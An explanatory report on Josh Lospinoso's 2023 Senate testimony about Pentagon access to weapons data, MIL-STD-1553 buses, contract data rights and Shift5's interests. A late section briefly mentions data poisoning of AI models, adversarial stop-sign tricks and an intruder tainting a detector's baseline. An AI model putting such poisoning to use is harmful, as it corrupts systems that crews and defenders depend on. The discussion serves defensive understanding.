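# Josh Lospinoso on the Pentagon's access to weapons data and its readiness for AI

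## Weapons data, data rights and Lospinoso's background

Josh Lospinoso is a former US Army cyber officer and a co-founder of Shift5, which sells equipment for recording and interpreting the data inside military vehicles. On 19 April 2023, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that most major American weapon systems are not "AI ready". He said that the Department of Defense (DoD) does not extract the data these systems generate as they run, and that in some cases its contracts do not allow it to.

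That claim is partly about engineering, specifically what happens to a measurement aboard an aircraft or a tank, and partly about law. The legal part can be confusing because engineers and procurement lawyers use the word "data" for different things.

### Onboard computers and data buses

Modern aircraft, armoured vehicles and submarines contain many small computers. In *Testimony by Dr. Josh Lospinoso To the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Lospinoso put the number at dozens, sometimes hundreds, in each major weapon system. They do jobs ranging from moving an aircraft's control surfaces to running a submarine's data radios. Shift5 lists components that include engine and transmission controllers, brakes, power controls, command displays and weapon controls.

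Many of these computers need data from one another. A cockpit display, for example, needs the output of the engine controller. A separate cable between every pair would be heavy and hard to maintain, so designers connect the computers to a data bus, the shared wiring over which they exchange messages.

The best-known military bus follows MIL-STD-1553, a standard the Pentagon published in 1973. Both the F-16 and the much newer F-35 use it. *AnoMili* (Levy, Maman and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. One computer, the bus controller, manages all the traffic. It polls up to 31 other devices, the remote terminals, on a schedule that the aircraft's designer sets in advance. It polls the urgent ones, such as those that operate the control surfaces, more often. A terminal transmits only when the controller commands it to. Every regular message goes out at least once per cycle, which typically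 lasts 40 to 640 milliseconds.

Every device on the bus can receive every transmission, so in principle a single recorder plugged in anywhere can capture all the traffic. The standard provides for such a device, called a bus monitor, which is allowed to record messages but not to take part in the exchange.

The same openness is a security weakness. Messages on a 1553 bus carry addresses but no authentication (proof of who sent them), so a compromised computer or an extra device on the wire can pass off false messages as genuine. *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (Stan, Elovici and colleagues, 2017) traces this to the original designers, who worked hard on fault tolerance (keeping the bus running when a part fails) and paid less attention to security. Levy and colleagues note that such spoofing also works against ARINC 429, a bus common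 on airliners, and CAN, the usual bus in cars and trucks. Lospinoso calls weapons built this way "complete trust systems".

### From sensor to analyst

An engine temperature reading, for example, starts as a voltage from a sensor, which the engine's computer converts into a number. At that computer's scheduled time, the bus controller sends it a command, and it replies with a status word and one or more data words, each 20 bits long. The cockpit display then updates. A fraction of a second later a new number replaces the old one, which is lost unless some device has stored it.

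This loss troubles Lospinoso most. According to his statement, no weapon system in 2018 collected all, or even nearly all, of its bus data. He gave no measurements to support this, and he has a commercial interest in the claim because he sells recorders. It is still plausible, because a 1553 bus works without a monitor.

A reading can also be lost earlier, if no sensor measures the part or if the engine's computer uses the number internally and never puts it on the bus. It can be lost later too, because someone has to get the recording off the aircraft, move it to a place with room to store it, and interpret it. Interpreting it is hard because the 1553 standard fixes the length and layout of a word but leaves its meaning to the aircraft's designers. An analyst needs a description of the interface to know that a string of bits is an exhaust temperature in degrees and not an oil pressure. The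 company that built the system should have that description but may not. According to a procurement playbook from George Mason University, defence contractors often don't know their own interfaces and need months to reverse-engineer them.

Even if the number reaches an analyst intact and software predicts from it that a bearing will soon fail, the forecast is useless until a mechanic replaces the bearing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined predictive maintenance in *Military Readiness* (2022). Predictive maintenance means replacing parts when evidence suggests they are wearing out, instead of on a fixed schedule or after they break. The Pentagon first issued a policy on it in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found pilot programmes on some weapons and a few encouraging cases, including the detection of faults on Apache helicopters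 and F/A-18 fighters that might otherwise have led to accidents. But the services still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. They blamed shortages of people, parts and technology, and also admitted to a cultural problem.

These findings support Lospinoso only in part. GAO noted that predictive maintenance can use data that weapons already produce and does not necessarily require new sensors, which fits his view that valuable data is going to waste. But GAO also listed more than four dozen types of vehicle, ship and aircraft that could already support predictive maintenance, and Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more* (2022) reported that not all of them were using it. The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the Right Fit for Predictive Military Maintenance* reported that the Air Force had two dashboards that tracked maintenance data for 16 weapon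 systems. So some data reached analysts before 2023, and some of the waste happened after collection, where a better recorder would not have helped.

### Licences and who paid for development

When the Pentagon buys a weapon, it owns the hardware but usually only holds a licence to the designs, manuals and software. The term "data rights" usually refers to what the licence allows. *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), a contract clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement rules, sets the standard terms for technical data. Under the clause, the Pentagon's rights depend mainly on who paid to develop the item that the data describes.

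| Licence | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government alone | Use, change and share the data for any purpose |
| Government purpose rights | The government and the company together | Use the data freely inside government, and share it outside for government purposes, which include competitive purchasing; after five years, or another agreed period, the rights become unlimited |
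| Limited rights | The company alone | Use the data inside government; share it outside only in narrow cases, such as emergency repair |
| Commercial terms | The company alone, for a commercial product | Whatever a separate clause or the company's own licence permits |

Software has its own clause, in which "restricted rights" are the counterpart of limited rights. In *Data Rights Relevant to Weapon Systems in Air Force Special Operations Command*, a RAND Corporation study, Camm, Whitmore and colleagues (2021) call the two sets of rules similar but not identical. They explain that limited rights in a drawing let the Air Force's own mechanics use it to repair a radar. To hire a rival firm for the same repair, the Air Force ordinarily needs government purpose rights, because it has to give that firm the drawing.

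Officials are supposed to apply the funding test at the lowest practicable level, part by part, so a single aircraft can have components under all of these licences. The five-year clock on government purpose rights starts when the parties sign the contract that requires the development work, not when the weapon enters service. In a slow programme, the rights may already be unlimited by the time the weapon needs repair. The playbook from George Mason University criticises the middle category from the company's side, because a firm that has paid for 99 percent of a technology can lose control of it if the government pays the last one percent.

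The funding test does not apply to some information. The government gets unlimited rights in "form, fit, and function" data, which describe a part well enough for someone to identify a substitute. It also gets unlimited rights in data necessary for installation, operation, maintenance or training, except detailed manufacturing or process data. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) asks Congress to clarify that exception because officials and contractors can disagree about what a repair requires. The parties may also negotiate a special licence, but it must give the government at least limited rights.

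To use a contractor's data, the Pentagon needs both the legal right to use it and a copy of it. Camm and colleagues found Air Force staff who had secured the proper rights but then failed to list the data among the contract's deliverables, or failed to take delivery before their authority under the contract ran out. Missing either the rights or the data can lead to vendor lock, where the Pentagon depends on one supplier because nobody else has the information or the rights to do the work.

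### Technical data and operational data

The clause defines technical data as recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature", in any form. Engineering drawings and repair manuals are the standard examples. The definition includes software documentation but excludes the software itself, along with financial and management information. Lospinoso is mostly concerned with a somewhat different category, operational data, which consists of the bus messages, sensor readings and fault codes that a weapon records or transmits while it runs. The clause defines about twenty terms, but operational data is not one of them.

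Read literally, the definition of technical data might still cover an engine temperature. Once a recorder has stored the temperature, it is recorded information, and it sounds technical. The statute behind the clause, which Counsel Stack's *Technical data* reproduces, adds only that the information must relate to supplies an agency has procured, which include engines. Courts have also had little guidance. SmallGovCon's *DFARS Data Rights Provisions in Action* describes a dispute in which the Court of Federal Claims found no definition of "technical" in the rules and looked the word up in a dictionary.

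However, the rest of the clause fits such readings badly. It deals with information that a contractor delivers. The contractor must list in advance any items it wants to restrict and mark the restriction on each page. The licence then depends on who paid to develop the engine. But no contractor delivers a temperature that an Air Force crew records on an Air Force flight, and there is no page to mark. The nearest the clause comes to covering operational data is a provision on test data, which gives the government unlimited rights if the contract made the test part of the work. Rights to everyday readings from a weapon in service seem to depend on the wording of the particular contract rather than on the standard licence categories. Lospinoso blamed "contractual obligations" for some of the Pentagon's trouble but named no contract, so it is hard to tell how common such terms are.

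The George Mason playbook deliberately separates the two kinds of data. It notes that large web companies own the data their users generate, and argues that the Pentagon cannot accept such an arrangement for data it needs to plan and fight a war. It recommends that the Pentagon obtain rights to operational data and to the interfaces between components, and let contractors keep the insides of their "black boxes" private.

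The interfaces matter because reading the operational data that passes through them requires technical data. The description an analyst needs to turn bus traffic into temperatures, for example, is technical data. The Pentagon might have the right to record the messages on its own aircraft and keep the recordings, yet be unable to read them because a contractor has not delivered the description or has restricted its use. A dispute over data rights in the strict sense can therefore determine whether the Pentagon can use its operational data.

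### Lospinoso and Shift5

As an Army captain and cyber officer, Lospinoso led teams that built dozens of hacking tools for the National Security Agency, Army Cyber Command and the Cyber National Mission Force, according to Mitchell's *Josh Lospinoso*, a profile for the news site DefenseScoop. He also co-founded RedOwl Analytics, which made software for detecting insider threats and which Raytheon bought in 2017. In 2018 he founded Shift5 with James Correnti and Michael Weigand, another Army veteran. According to the company, Lospinoso and Weigand had contributed during their service to a GAO report, published that year, on the poor state of cybersecurity in weapon systems.

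The company sells hardware and software that capture the traffic on a vehicle's data buses and translate it into a form that maintenance crews and security teams can use. SecurityWeek reported in 2023 that its customers included railways and airlines, among them JetBlue. *Shift5 Wins US Army OTA to Deliver Prototype Vehicle Security System* (Sybert, 2020) describes an early military sale, a $2.6 million prototype security system for Army vehicles. In December 2025 the company announced a contract worth up to $9.9 million to develop upgrades to the 1553 bus on the Air Force's F-16s (Shift5, 2025). Two months later it joined the defence company Anduril in an Army command-and-control project, where its product gathers data on the health of vehicles of different makes and passes it to commanders (Shift5, 2026).

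Lospinoso therefore stood to gain from what he recommended. He asked Congress to require every major weapon system to collect its data, and to spend the money on products already on the market, while he was chief executive of Shift5, which made such products. He did not hide the connection, and Shift5's copyright notice is on every page of his written statement. His interest does not make him wrong, and after years of attacking and instrumenting these machines he probably knows things that an auditor does not. But the less data the Pentagon collects, the larger the potential market for his company, so his claims about how little it collects need support from people without a financial interest.

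In early 2026 that market was still modest for Shift5. Washington Technology's *Shift5 hires former L3Harris exec as interim CEO* put the company's unclassified revenue from contracts it held directly with the government at about $11.3 million over the previous twelve months, 91 percent of it from the Air Force. Investors evidently expected more, since they had put in $75 million in September 2025. Shift5 has since announced a five-year Army contract worth $99 million, which would bring in nearly twice that $11.3 million each year.

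Lospinoso no longer runs Shift5 day to day. On 26 January 2026 the company named Toby Magsig, a retired Army officer and an executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, as president and interim chief executive (Shift5, 2026). Lospinoso stayed on as founder and board member to work on long-term plans and major products. Washington Technology's *Shift5's board stays with Magsig, names him full-time CEO* reports that in June the board filled several other senior posts, none of them with Lospinoso, and made Magsig's appointment permanent.

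## Lospinoso's argument and proposals

Lospinoso testified at the April 2023 hearing of the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee with Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. The subcommittee considered, among other things, how far the Pentagon had followed the advice of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

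In his written statement, *Outside perspectives to inform understanding of the state of Artificial Intelligence*, Lospinoso told the senators two "facts", that most major weapon systems are not AI-ready and that the Pentagon cannot solve their cybersecurity without AI. The two claims need different evidence, but he proposed collecting weapons data as the remedy for both.

### What "AI-ready" means

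Lospinoso considers a weapon AI-ready when the Pentagon can collect, translate, enrich, store and process its data. For the engine temperature, a recorder has to save the reading and software has to convert its bits into degrees. Enriching the reading means adding context, such as the location, time and phase of flight listed in a Shift5 product sheet (2023). This context matters because a temperature that is normal at take-off may be a warning sign in level cruise. The services then need storage for the readings and enough computing power to run models on them.

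Lospinoso said the weapons are currently "incapable of hosting" AI, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. He asked for edge computing, meaning processors on the vehicle, and a way to move terabytes of recordings from the field to the cloud.

Lospinoso put data first because a model trained on bad data produces bad results, which in a weapon could endanger the crew. He wrote that data scientists will tell you 90 percent of their work is preparing data.

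Lospinoso's claim that "most" weapons fall short is hard to check because he gave no count and named no weapon that passes or fails the test. A system can fail by lacking any one of the five abilities, so the claim may well be true, but Congress can learn little from it about what to fix on which aircraft.

### From insecure weapons to AI

The defence policy law for 2016 required the Pentagon to assess the cyber vulnerabilities of its weapons, and Lospinoso and his colleagues spent a long time studying them. He wrote that mobile phones look like "impregnable fortresses" next to these weapons. GAO reached a similar view in 2018. The designers of some older weapons had assumed that the machines would stay disconnected from other networks once they left the factory. Many now have radio or satellite links, and crews plug maintenance laptops into nearly all of them. An attack could achieve its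 aim simply by keeping a squadron of fighters on the ground.

Lospinoso proposed securing the weapons with methods developed over thirty years to protect office networks, such as layered defences, software patches, access controls and incident response plans. He ruled out redesigning the weapons with secure electronics and protocols because it would take too long and cost too much. Defenders have to see what is happening inside a weapon to choose among the office-network methods and keep them current. He therefore called observability "the first step", and observability requires data collection.

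Once the data is available, software can detect intruders by classifying traffic as benign or malicious. Lospinoso had described the method in an interview that Shift5 published in early 2022. Operators log enough hours of traffic to establish a baseline of normal behaviour. Fixed rules then catch attacks that analysts have seen before, and machine learning looks for departures from the baseline that might be new attacks. The method should suit a 1553 bus because its traffic follows a schedule. A message that arrives outside its slot, or passes between two computers that do not normally exchange it, ought to stand out.

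He gave the senators two reasons why people could not do this without AI. The Pentagon will never have enough staff to go through what he called a "biblical deluge" of data. The work also requires telling a failing part from a cyberattack, since either can produce odd traffic.

These are good reasons to use AI, but they do not show that security is impossible without it. Rules handle known attacks, by Lospinoso's own account, and patches and access controls need no AI. He wrote that several algorithms are "very good" at detecting many kinds of attack on weapons, but he did not name them or give error rates. He also used the term "intrusion prevention" for what he described as detection, which still leaves a person or another system to stop the attack after the alarm.

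Lospinoso's last point is that the same recordings can serve several purposes. Traffic that reveals an intruder may also reveal a worn part, and traffic from a whole fleet can show a commander which vehicles are fit to fight. He said that Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and commanders of all the services, could not work without this information about the fleet.

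Some evidence supports the claim about shared recordings. Shift5 (2024) reported that Air Force Special Operations Command had used the company's equipment on an operational aircraft to find both security and maintenance anomalies, and had streamed them to a Pentagon cloud in real time. A vendor's account of a demonstration on one aircraft is too little to show how often the alarms would be right.

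### Why the data is missing

Near the end of the hearing, Senator Gary Peters suggested that the weapons were collecting data but that nobody was bringing it together in one place. Lospinoso replied that the "vast majority" of the data "evaporates into the ether" before it can be brought together.

One cause Lospinoso gave was that the Pentagon had not made the investment. Another was a "funding and requirements problem" with older weapons, which he had heard about from the officials who run individual weapon programmes. He was speaking about cybersecurity, but he also asked for funding and requirements to make weapons AI-ready. A manager whose programme has no requirement to record bus traffic has little reason, and probably no budget, to buy a recorder. Lospinoso saw "great progress" in writing security into the requirements for new weapons.

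He also blamed the prime contractors, which hold the main contracts for weapon systems. He said that in some cases they "lock that data up" because they want to build further products and services on it.

These causes need different remedies. Funding would pay for recorders where the Pentagon has not invested in them, and a requirement would make reluctant programmes install them. Neither would help much where a company controls access to the data.

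Lospinoso's written statement is more cautious on this point than his reply to Peters. In it, he wrote that the Pentagon cannot extract the data "in some cases due to contractual obligations", and he did not mention the primes or their motives. The Pentagon would have to renegotiate a contract that forbids extraction, but if a company makes extraction difficult, an engineer might still be able to get the data by connecting a recorder to the bus.

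He did not say how much of the missing data is due to each cause, and he named no company or programme. His testimony therefore does not show whether the primes' control of data is a main or minor reason for the gap. He told the senators that when he was in uniform, it drove him "absolutely crazy" that the military could take a vehicle into combat and be unable to collect or own its data. He had already described operators as "locked out" of onboard data in the 2022 interview, but he did not blame contractors there.

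### Data as a lasting advantage

Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the subcommittee, asked whether data matters more than the algorithm that learns from it. Matheny compared AI to a stool whose legs are data, algorithms and computing power. Lospinoso argued that algorithms eventually spread to everyone because researchers publish papers and doctoral theses about them, so guarding a model gives only a temporary advantage. He said data is the leg "that our adversaries won't have".

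Matheny supplied a necessary premise for this argument when he said that American forces, which operate all over the world, collect more militarily relevant data, from more platforms, than any other country's forces. He credited the observation to the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment, whose office compares US military strength with that of its rivals.

The argument is strongest for operational data. China can copy a published algorithm, but it cannot generate years of data-bus traffic from American aircraft on real missions. Flight data that isn't recorded is also lost permanently, whereas engineers can retrain a poor model later.

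However, the advantage lasts only while the data stays secret, and Lospinoso wanted the data "broadly available across the Department". Every additional user or database could give a spy another way to steal it. He did not discuss how to balance wide use against secrecy.

He was also unclear about how strictly data has to come before AI. Sankar had just urged the senators not to wait for a perfect data foundation, because data and algorithms have to improve together. Lospinoso said he completely agreed with everything the panel had said. Yet he wrote in his statement that the military can "unleash these algorithms" only after it has built the foundation.

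### The four proposals

Lospinoso asked Congress to require every major weapon system to collect, translate, enrich and share its data. He wanted full data streams from every weapon system, but he did not compare the cost of storing and moving all that data with the cost of keeping only the useful messages. He also did not set a deadline, a common format or a penalty, or say whether an aircraft close to retirement would need a recorder. He called for "straightforward, unambiguous metrics" of how well AI-equipped weapons perform but did not propose any.

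He also wanted Congress to fund the requirement, but he named no sum and did not separate the price of the equipment from the yearly cost of storage, data links and analysts. His co-founder Michael Weigand was more specific about the budget process in *Apply Weapon Systems Data to Maintain Superiority*, a sponsored article in Foreign Policy that Weigand alone signed. Weigand complained that officials lack spare money for new priorities within the Pentagon's three-year planning cycle. He also wanted the Pentagon to stick to open designs, which it can extend later, and to fit older weapons with a central computer that gathers data from all the other computers.

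Lospinoso argued that the money should go to "readily available technology solutions" rather than further study. He said industry had already built the tools, including certified hardware that can record data from every bus. As evidence, he wrote that the military had completed its "first full-fleet deployment" in 2022 and had already shared many terabytes of data from that fleet.

This is the most concrete claim in the testimony, and it is difficult to verify because he named neither the fleet nor the supplier. He may have meant a fleet of special operations aircraft. Shift5 (2021) announced a contract to monitor such aircraft in October 2021, after trials in which it collected hundreds of flight hours of data. But the company did not identify the type of aircraft or describe a whole fleet, so the connection is a guess.

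There is better evidence that a certified product existed. On 6 April 2023, thirteen days before the hearing, Shift5 (2023) announced its first "authority to operate" across different platforms. This is a Pentagon approval that equipment is secure enough to use, and it does not establish that the equipment finds intruders or predicts failures. Wide use was slow to follow. In January 2026 Shift5's chairman, the retired general Richard Clarke, still described "mass-scale deployment" as the company's next step.

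Lospinoso's impatience with studies is understandable, since GAO had described the security problem five years earlier. But a study could have supplied the numbers his case lacks, such as how much data each weapon loses and why. Without them, Congress would be buying recorders before it knew where recorders would fix the data loss.

Lospinoso's fourth proposal was for the Pentagon to own the data its weapons generate. He did not say whether this would apply to existing contracts or whether the prime contractors would receive compensation. He also left out the interface descriptions, which the Pentagon would not get by owning that data. Companies and officials have disagreed over how far the Pentagon's control of such data should go.

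All four proposals would help Shift5, though not equally. The requirement and the money would create demand for recorders, and the preference for existing products would favour a firm that already had one approved. Lospinoso's wording is also close to the company's marketing. He praised software for "full-take data capture", a phrase that appears on Shift5's product sheet beside promises to enrich and translate data. Even a small share of the work on every major weapon system would probably have multiplied the company's modest revenue from defence contracts. Competitors would have gained too, and the proposals would not have stopped a prime contractor from building the recorder itself.

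Government ownership of the data is the proposal that would affect Shift5 in the most mixed way. It would open up data that a prime contractor now controls, which would help any independent supplier, but it could also restrict what Shift5 does with the recordings. In the 2022 interview, Lospinoso said that Shift5 defends better as it collects more data, because it keeps writing new detection rules from the attacks it observes. If the government owns the recordings, someone has to decide who owns the rules and models that a contractor derives from them. Otherwise, the Pentagon could end up depending on the company that interprets its data instead of on a prime contractor.

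### His own limits on military AI

Lospinoso did not want the military to put AI into everything at once. After the hearing, Bajak interviewed him for the Associated Press in *‘Adversarial AI’ a threat to military systems, Shift5′s Lospinoso says*. Lospinoso said that adding AI for maintenance or intelligence to today's weapons meant building "on top of a house of cards". He said the weapons would remain "profoundly vulnerable" even without added AI, and that securing them would take a very long time. He still saw a role for AI in defending them.

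AI brings its own weaknesses. At the hearing he warned that a few dots on a stop sign can make a self-driving car mistake it for a green light, and that an enemy can tamper with a model's training data, which is known as data poisoning. He told Bajak that data poisoning was not yet widespread. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016.

The defence he recommends faces the same danger. If an intruder is already on the bus while operators record their baseline, the software may learn to treat the intruder's messages as normal.

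He spoke most firmly about using AI to make lethal decisions, saying that the algorithms and the data behind them were far from "ready for prime time". He had told the senators that because AI models are brittle, they need human oversight and he hoped pilots would stay in aircraft for a considerable time. But he opposed a pause in development. He argued that other countries would build autonomous weapons anyway, and that the United States would lose its say over the rules for using them if it stopped its own research.

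### Statements since the hearing

Lospinoso seems to have published little argument of his own since 2023. Shift5's list of announcements and articles, *Insights*, includes no essay under his name up to June 2026. His later remarks are mainly short quotations in press releases, on the same themes. In April 2024, when Shift5 won work on the V-22 Osprey, he spoke of using data to make decisions that would make the aircraft safer and more reliable. The same year, in General Atomics' *Modernization of Reaper through Onboard Data Access and Analysis Increases Cybersecurity, Readiness*, he called access to real-time data central to keeping an advantage in a future with more unmanned weapons.

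The tone towards manufacturers is different, however. Lospinoso described working with General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, as "one of the most efficient and effective ways" for special operations forces to get at their data. He said this in a press release shared with a business partner, where criticism is unlikely, so he had not necessarily changed his mind about the prime contractors.

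A later agreement is harder to reconcile with what he told Peters. Boeing's *Near-real-time data powers faster fault and threat detection* (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with Shift5 on 21 January 2026, five days before Lospinoso's departure as chief executive became public. The companies chose to explore the C-17, a Boeing transport aircraft, first. Shift5's hardware would capture the onboard data and could feed it to Boeing's predictive maintenance software and Shift5's own threat detection. Boeing would then be building a service on data from an aircraft it had made, which is what Lospinoso had accused the prime contractors of wanting to do. The arrangement is compatible with his proposal only if the Air Force owns the recordings and is free to give them to a competitor.

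## Who should control the data

The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Manchin, supported Lospinoso's proposal that the Pentagon own its weapons data. In his opening statement, published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023), he called data the Pentagon's most crucial resource for developing AI. If the military collects data on a mission, he said, "the Pentagon owns it" and should be able to use it across all its systems.

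Manchin spoke as though ownership were settled, but Lospinoso complained that the military could not own the data from vehicles it took into combat. They may have had different situations in mind. An Air Force crew that records its own flight at least holds the recording. But when a reading is only in a company's maintenance software, the Pentagon may have a good claim to it and still be unable to use it. Manchin did see a practical problem, because he later asked how to keep data from being "limited by silos between private contractors".

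Senator Peters was more reserved. When Lospinoso accused the prime contractors of locking up data, Peters replied only that he would like to pursue the matter with him "at some point". Matheny then turned to the shortage of AI talent, and no senator returned to data ownership before the hearing ended.

### The case for contractor control

The public case for contractor control is mostly about designs, manuals and software, not data such as engine temperatures. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025) that companies that invest their own money in defence technology should keep the intellectual property. Many of these technologies also have commercial uses.

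*Who Controls the Wrench*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that manufacturers have less reason to do research if they expect rivals to receive their repair information. Those rivals can do the same work for less because they never paid for the research. The Pentagon tried a similar approach in the 1980s, and it was very controversial. However, CSIS also credits the Navy and Air Force with large savings and better reliability when they found second suppliers for missiles in the 1970s and 1980s.

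The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* (2026) extends the argument to newer companies. Many of them depend on commercial customers and guard their inventions against Chinese cyber theft. They might not sell to the Pentagon if they had to hand over their technical data.

This prediction is reasonable, but outsiders have little evidence to check it against. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for cost data and financial projections during the debate over the fiscal 2025 defence bill. Regulatory Oversight's *Contractors Oppose the Right to Repair Mandate Proposed Under NDAA 2025* (2024) objected that companies normally keep such information confidential. That is true, but it means Congress has to take the industry's forecast on trust. Warren's later *Letter to National Defense Industrial Association Debunking Myths About Right to Repair* dismissed the association's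 case as "unproven conjectures and self-serving projections".

Lexington also argues that the Pentagon can already negotiate for the rights it needs. Its example is the Air Force's programme for combat drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded two contracts for the aircraft and six separate ones for the software that runs their missions. It could split the work because the aircraft have a standard interface that accepts software from other suppliers.

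The Pentagon has much less bargaining power with older weapons. According to CSIS, the manufacturer of an Army helicopter quoted $990 million for the technical data the Army needed to maintain the rotor blades itself. A contractor on an Army drone programme quoted $2 billion for data to support maintenance and repair analysis. GAO describes a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes whose weapons were already in service. Half had gaps in data or rights that hindered competitive buying and in-house repair, and nearly half considered the quoted prices unfair or unreasonable.

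Those are the buyers' opinions, and a company asked to give up years of repair income will want a high price for it. But they show that freedom to negotiate helps the Pentagon little once it has only one possible seller. The officials who advise programmes on intellectual property told GAO that the Pentagon has the most leverage early in a purchase.

### Sharing with access controls

Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told the senators that a mandate to share all data because it belongs to the government was "great in theory". In practice, he said, people with different interests will share only if they trust the system that holds the data. The system has to label the data, control who can see it and limit what they may use it for.

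Palantir sells software for managing data in this way, so Sankar had a commercial interest too. But his point addresses a risk that Lospinoso did not discuss, that sharing data widely would make it easier to steal. Controlling each user's access would reduce that risk without confining the data to one office.

Sankar's proposal does not settle who owns the data, because someone with authority over it still has to set the access rules. Government ownership alone would also not have prevented some of the data loss he described. He said that wherever Palantir had begun work in a new operational setting, it found data that people had been throwing away because older software could not use it to make a decision.

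The House proposed a version of controlled access for technical data in its fiscal 2026 defence bill. As CSIS describes it, the Pentagon would have had access to all the technical data and software it needed to maintain a weapon, and paid each time it used them. The manufacturer would have kept the information from competitors and earned a steady income. The military would have received the latest versions, but would have depended on the manufacturer for access, including in wartime.

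### When a recording cannot be read

Even if the Pentagon owns a recording of bus traffic, its analysts cannot decode the messages without the interface description.

If the contract didn't include that description, the Air Force can try to buy it or pay the manufacturer to decode the recording. It can also reverse-engineer the messages, for example by running the engine at several power settings and looking for the bits that change. That might work for a temperature, but it would be slow for thousands of different messages, and mistakes could go unnoticed.

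If the Air Force has the description with only limited rights, its own analysts can use it to decode the traffic, but they ordinarily cannot give it to an outside company such as Shift5 to write the decoding software. The Air Force could claim unlimited rights by arguing that the description is operating or maintenance data, but the contractor might dispute that.

A gap in technical data could block operational data in this way, but a documented case is hard to find. The F-35 comes closest. Officials told GAO that the technical data they formally receive is a fixed copy from the contractor's systems and is often out of date. To see the current version, the programme has to contract for access to those systems. The prime contractor therefore controls information the military needs, but that information is technical data for maintenance. None of GAO's examples involves a company withholding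 bus traffic or sensor readings. Lospinoso's claim that prime contractors lock up operational data is plausible, but it still depends on his word.

Shift5's work with General Atomics and its agreement with Boeing are evidence that some primes accept outside recorders. They are weaker evidence against Lospinoso's charge that primes keep data for their own products, because Boeing could use the C-17 data in its own products. A better test of that charge would be whether a prime helps a company that wants to use the data to compete with it.

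### GAO's study of five programmes

GAO's 2025 study is the best independent evidence on how missing data rights affect weapons in service. The Senate requested it in the report on its fiscal 2024 defence bill, the first such bill after Lospinoso's hearing, but GAO does not link the request to him. The auditors worked from March 2024 to September 2025. They read the planning documents and contracts of five programmes, interviewed officials and maintenance staff, and asked what technical data each programme had bought and received.

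| Weapon | What the programme lacked | Effect | How it coped |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 fighter | Rights for radio-frequency cables, which it had sought for more than a decade | Repairs generally followed the manufacturer's schedule | Took cables from grounded aircraft |
| F-35 fighter | Technical data for repairing serious corrosion | Repairs took longer because there were too few contractors | Began buying technical data in stages |
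| Littoral Combat Ship | Rights that manufacturers held for parts and repairs | One crane repair waited two and a half weeks for the manufacturer to attend | Contracted directly with component makers |
| Stryker armoured vehicle | Unlimited rights for the base vehicle | The Army awarded a support contract without competition, for about $534 million over five years | Obtained full data for a new weapon system fitted to the vehicle |
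| Virginia-class submarine | Rights for certain components | Repairs followed the suppliers' schedules | Planned to stock more spare parts |

All five programmes had vendor lock. GAO chose them partly because it or others had already reported problems with their data rights, so the study cannot show how common vendor lock is across the Pentagon. The effects on cost are also uncertain. The $534 million is the full price of the Stryker support contract, and without rival bids nobody can tell how much the Army could have saved.

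The Stryker programme also shows that the Pentagon can get the data it needs if it asks at the right time. In the competition to fit the new weapon system, the Army gave higher ratings to bidders that offered more data rights, and it obtained complete technical data. The F/A-18 programme bought a similar package with its last production lot. Under that deal, the government can freely share some of the data with other companies. For the rest, the prime contractor either has the right of first refusal on certain work or restricts access to a few officials.

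The military programmes also contributed to the trouble. GAO had recommended in 2014 that the F-35 programme write an intellectual property strategy, and the programme released one in July 2025. The F/A-18 programme still had none, and the strategies of the other four all lacked elements that Pentagon policy requires. Stryker officials were unsure whether they had reviewed all the data they had received. F/A-18 officials, however, said they had rejected 80 percent of the contractor's deliveries because of improper markings.

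The Pentagon sometimes has rights it doesn't know about. An Air Force team built a tool that searches old contracts and technical orders, and the F-15 programme used it to learn that the government had full rights to a troublesome part. GAO reported that the tool had funding problems, and by February 2025 only the team that built it could use it. A law giving the Pentagon more rights would be of limited use if officials can't find the rights they already have.

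Lexington objects that data rights are not the main cause of poor readiness. It cites a separate GAO study of Army ground vehicles, in which a lack of parts accounted for 70 percent of the Bradley fighting vehicle's readiness shortfalls. But missing data rights can cause a shortage of parts. The F/A-18 programme lacked the rights it needed to have another company make its cables, so mechanics took cables from other aircraft. The Bradley figure may therefore include some shortages that better data rights would have prevented. Lexington is right, though, that skilled staff and maintenance schedules matter too.

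The GAO study supports Lospinoso only indirectly. It shows that relying on a contractor for drawings, manuals and repair data can delay work on a weapon, but GAO did not determine how much operational data the five weapons lose or whether any contract forbids the Pentagon from collecting it.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's three recommendations, which covered guidance for weapons already in service, tools for checking deliveries and a way to share lessons between programmes. In September 2026, GAO still listed all three as open. The Pentagon said that its intellectual property advisers lacked the resources for a technical analysis of the tools, and it expected to publish the new guidance in July 2027. GAO had also found no action by Congress on its request to clarify which repair data the government may use freely.

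### Right to repair in Congress

Congress has mostly approached data rights through the "right to repair", the idea that the military should be able to get the parts, tools and information it needs to fix its own equipment. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll made the case for it in 2025 by holding up a fin for the external fuel tank of a Black Hawk helicopter. The supplier charged $14,000 for a replacement. In 43 days, Driscoll's team scanned and reverse-engineered the part and printed a prototype for $3,000. The saving may be smaller once the Army pays for engineering and safety tests. CSIS points out that the Pentagon becomes responsible for safety when it takes over a repair from the manufacturer.

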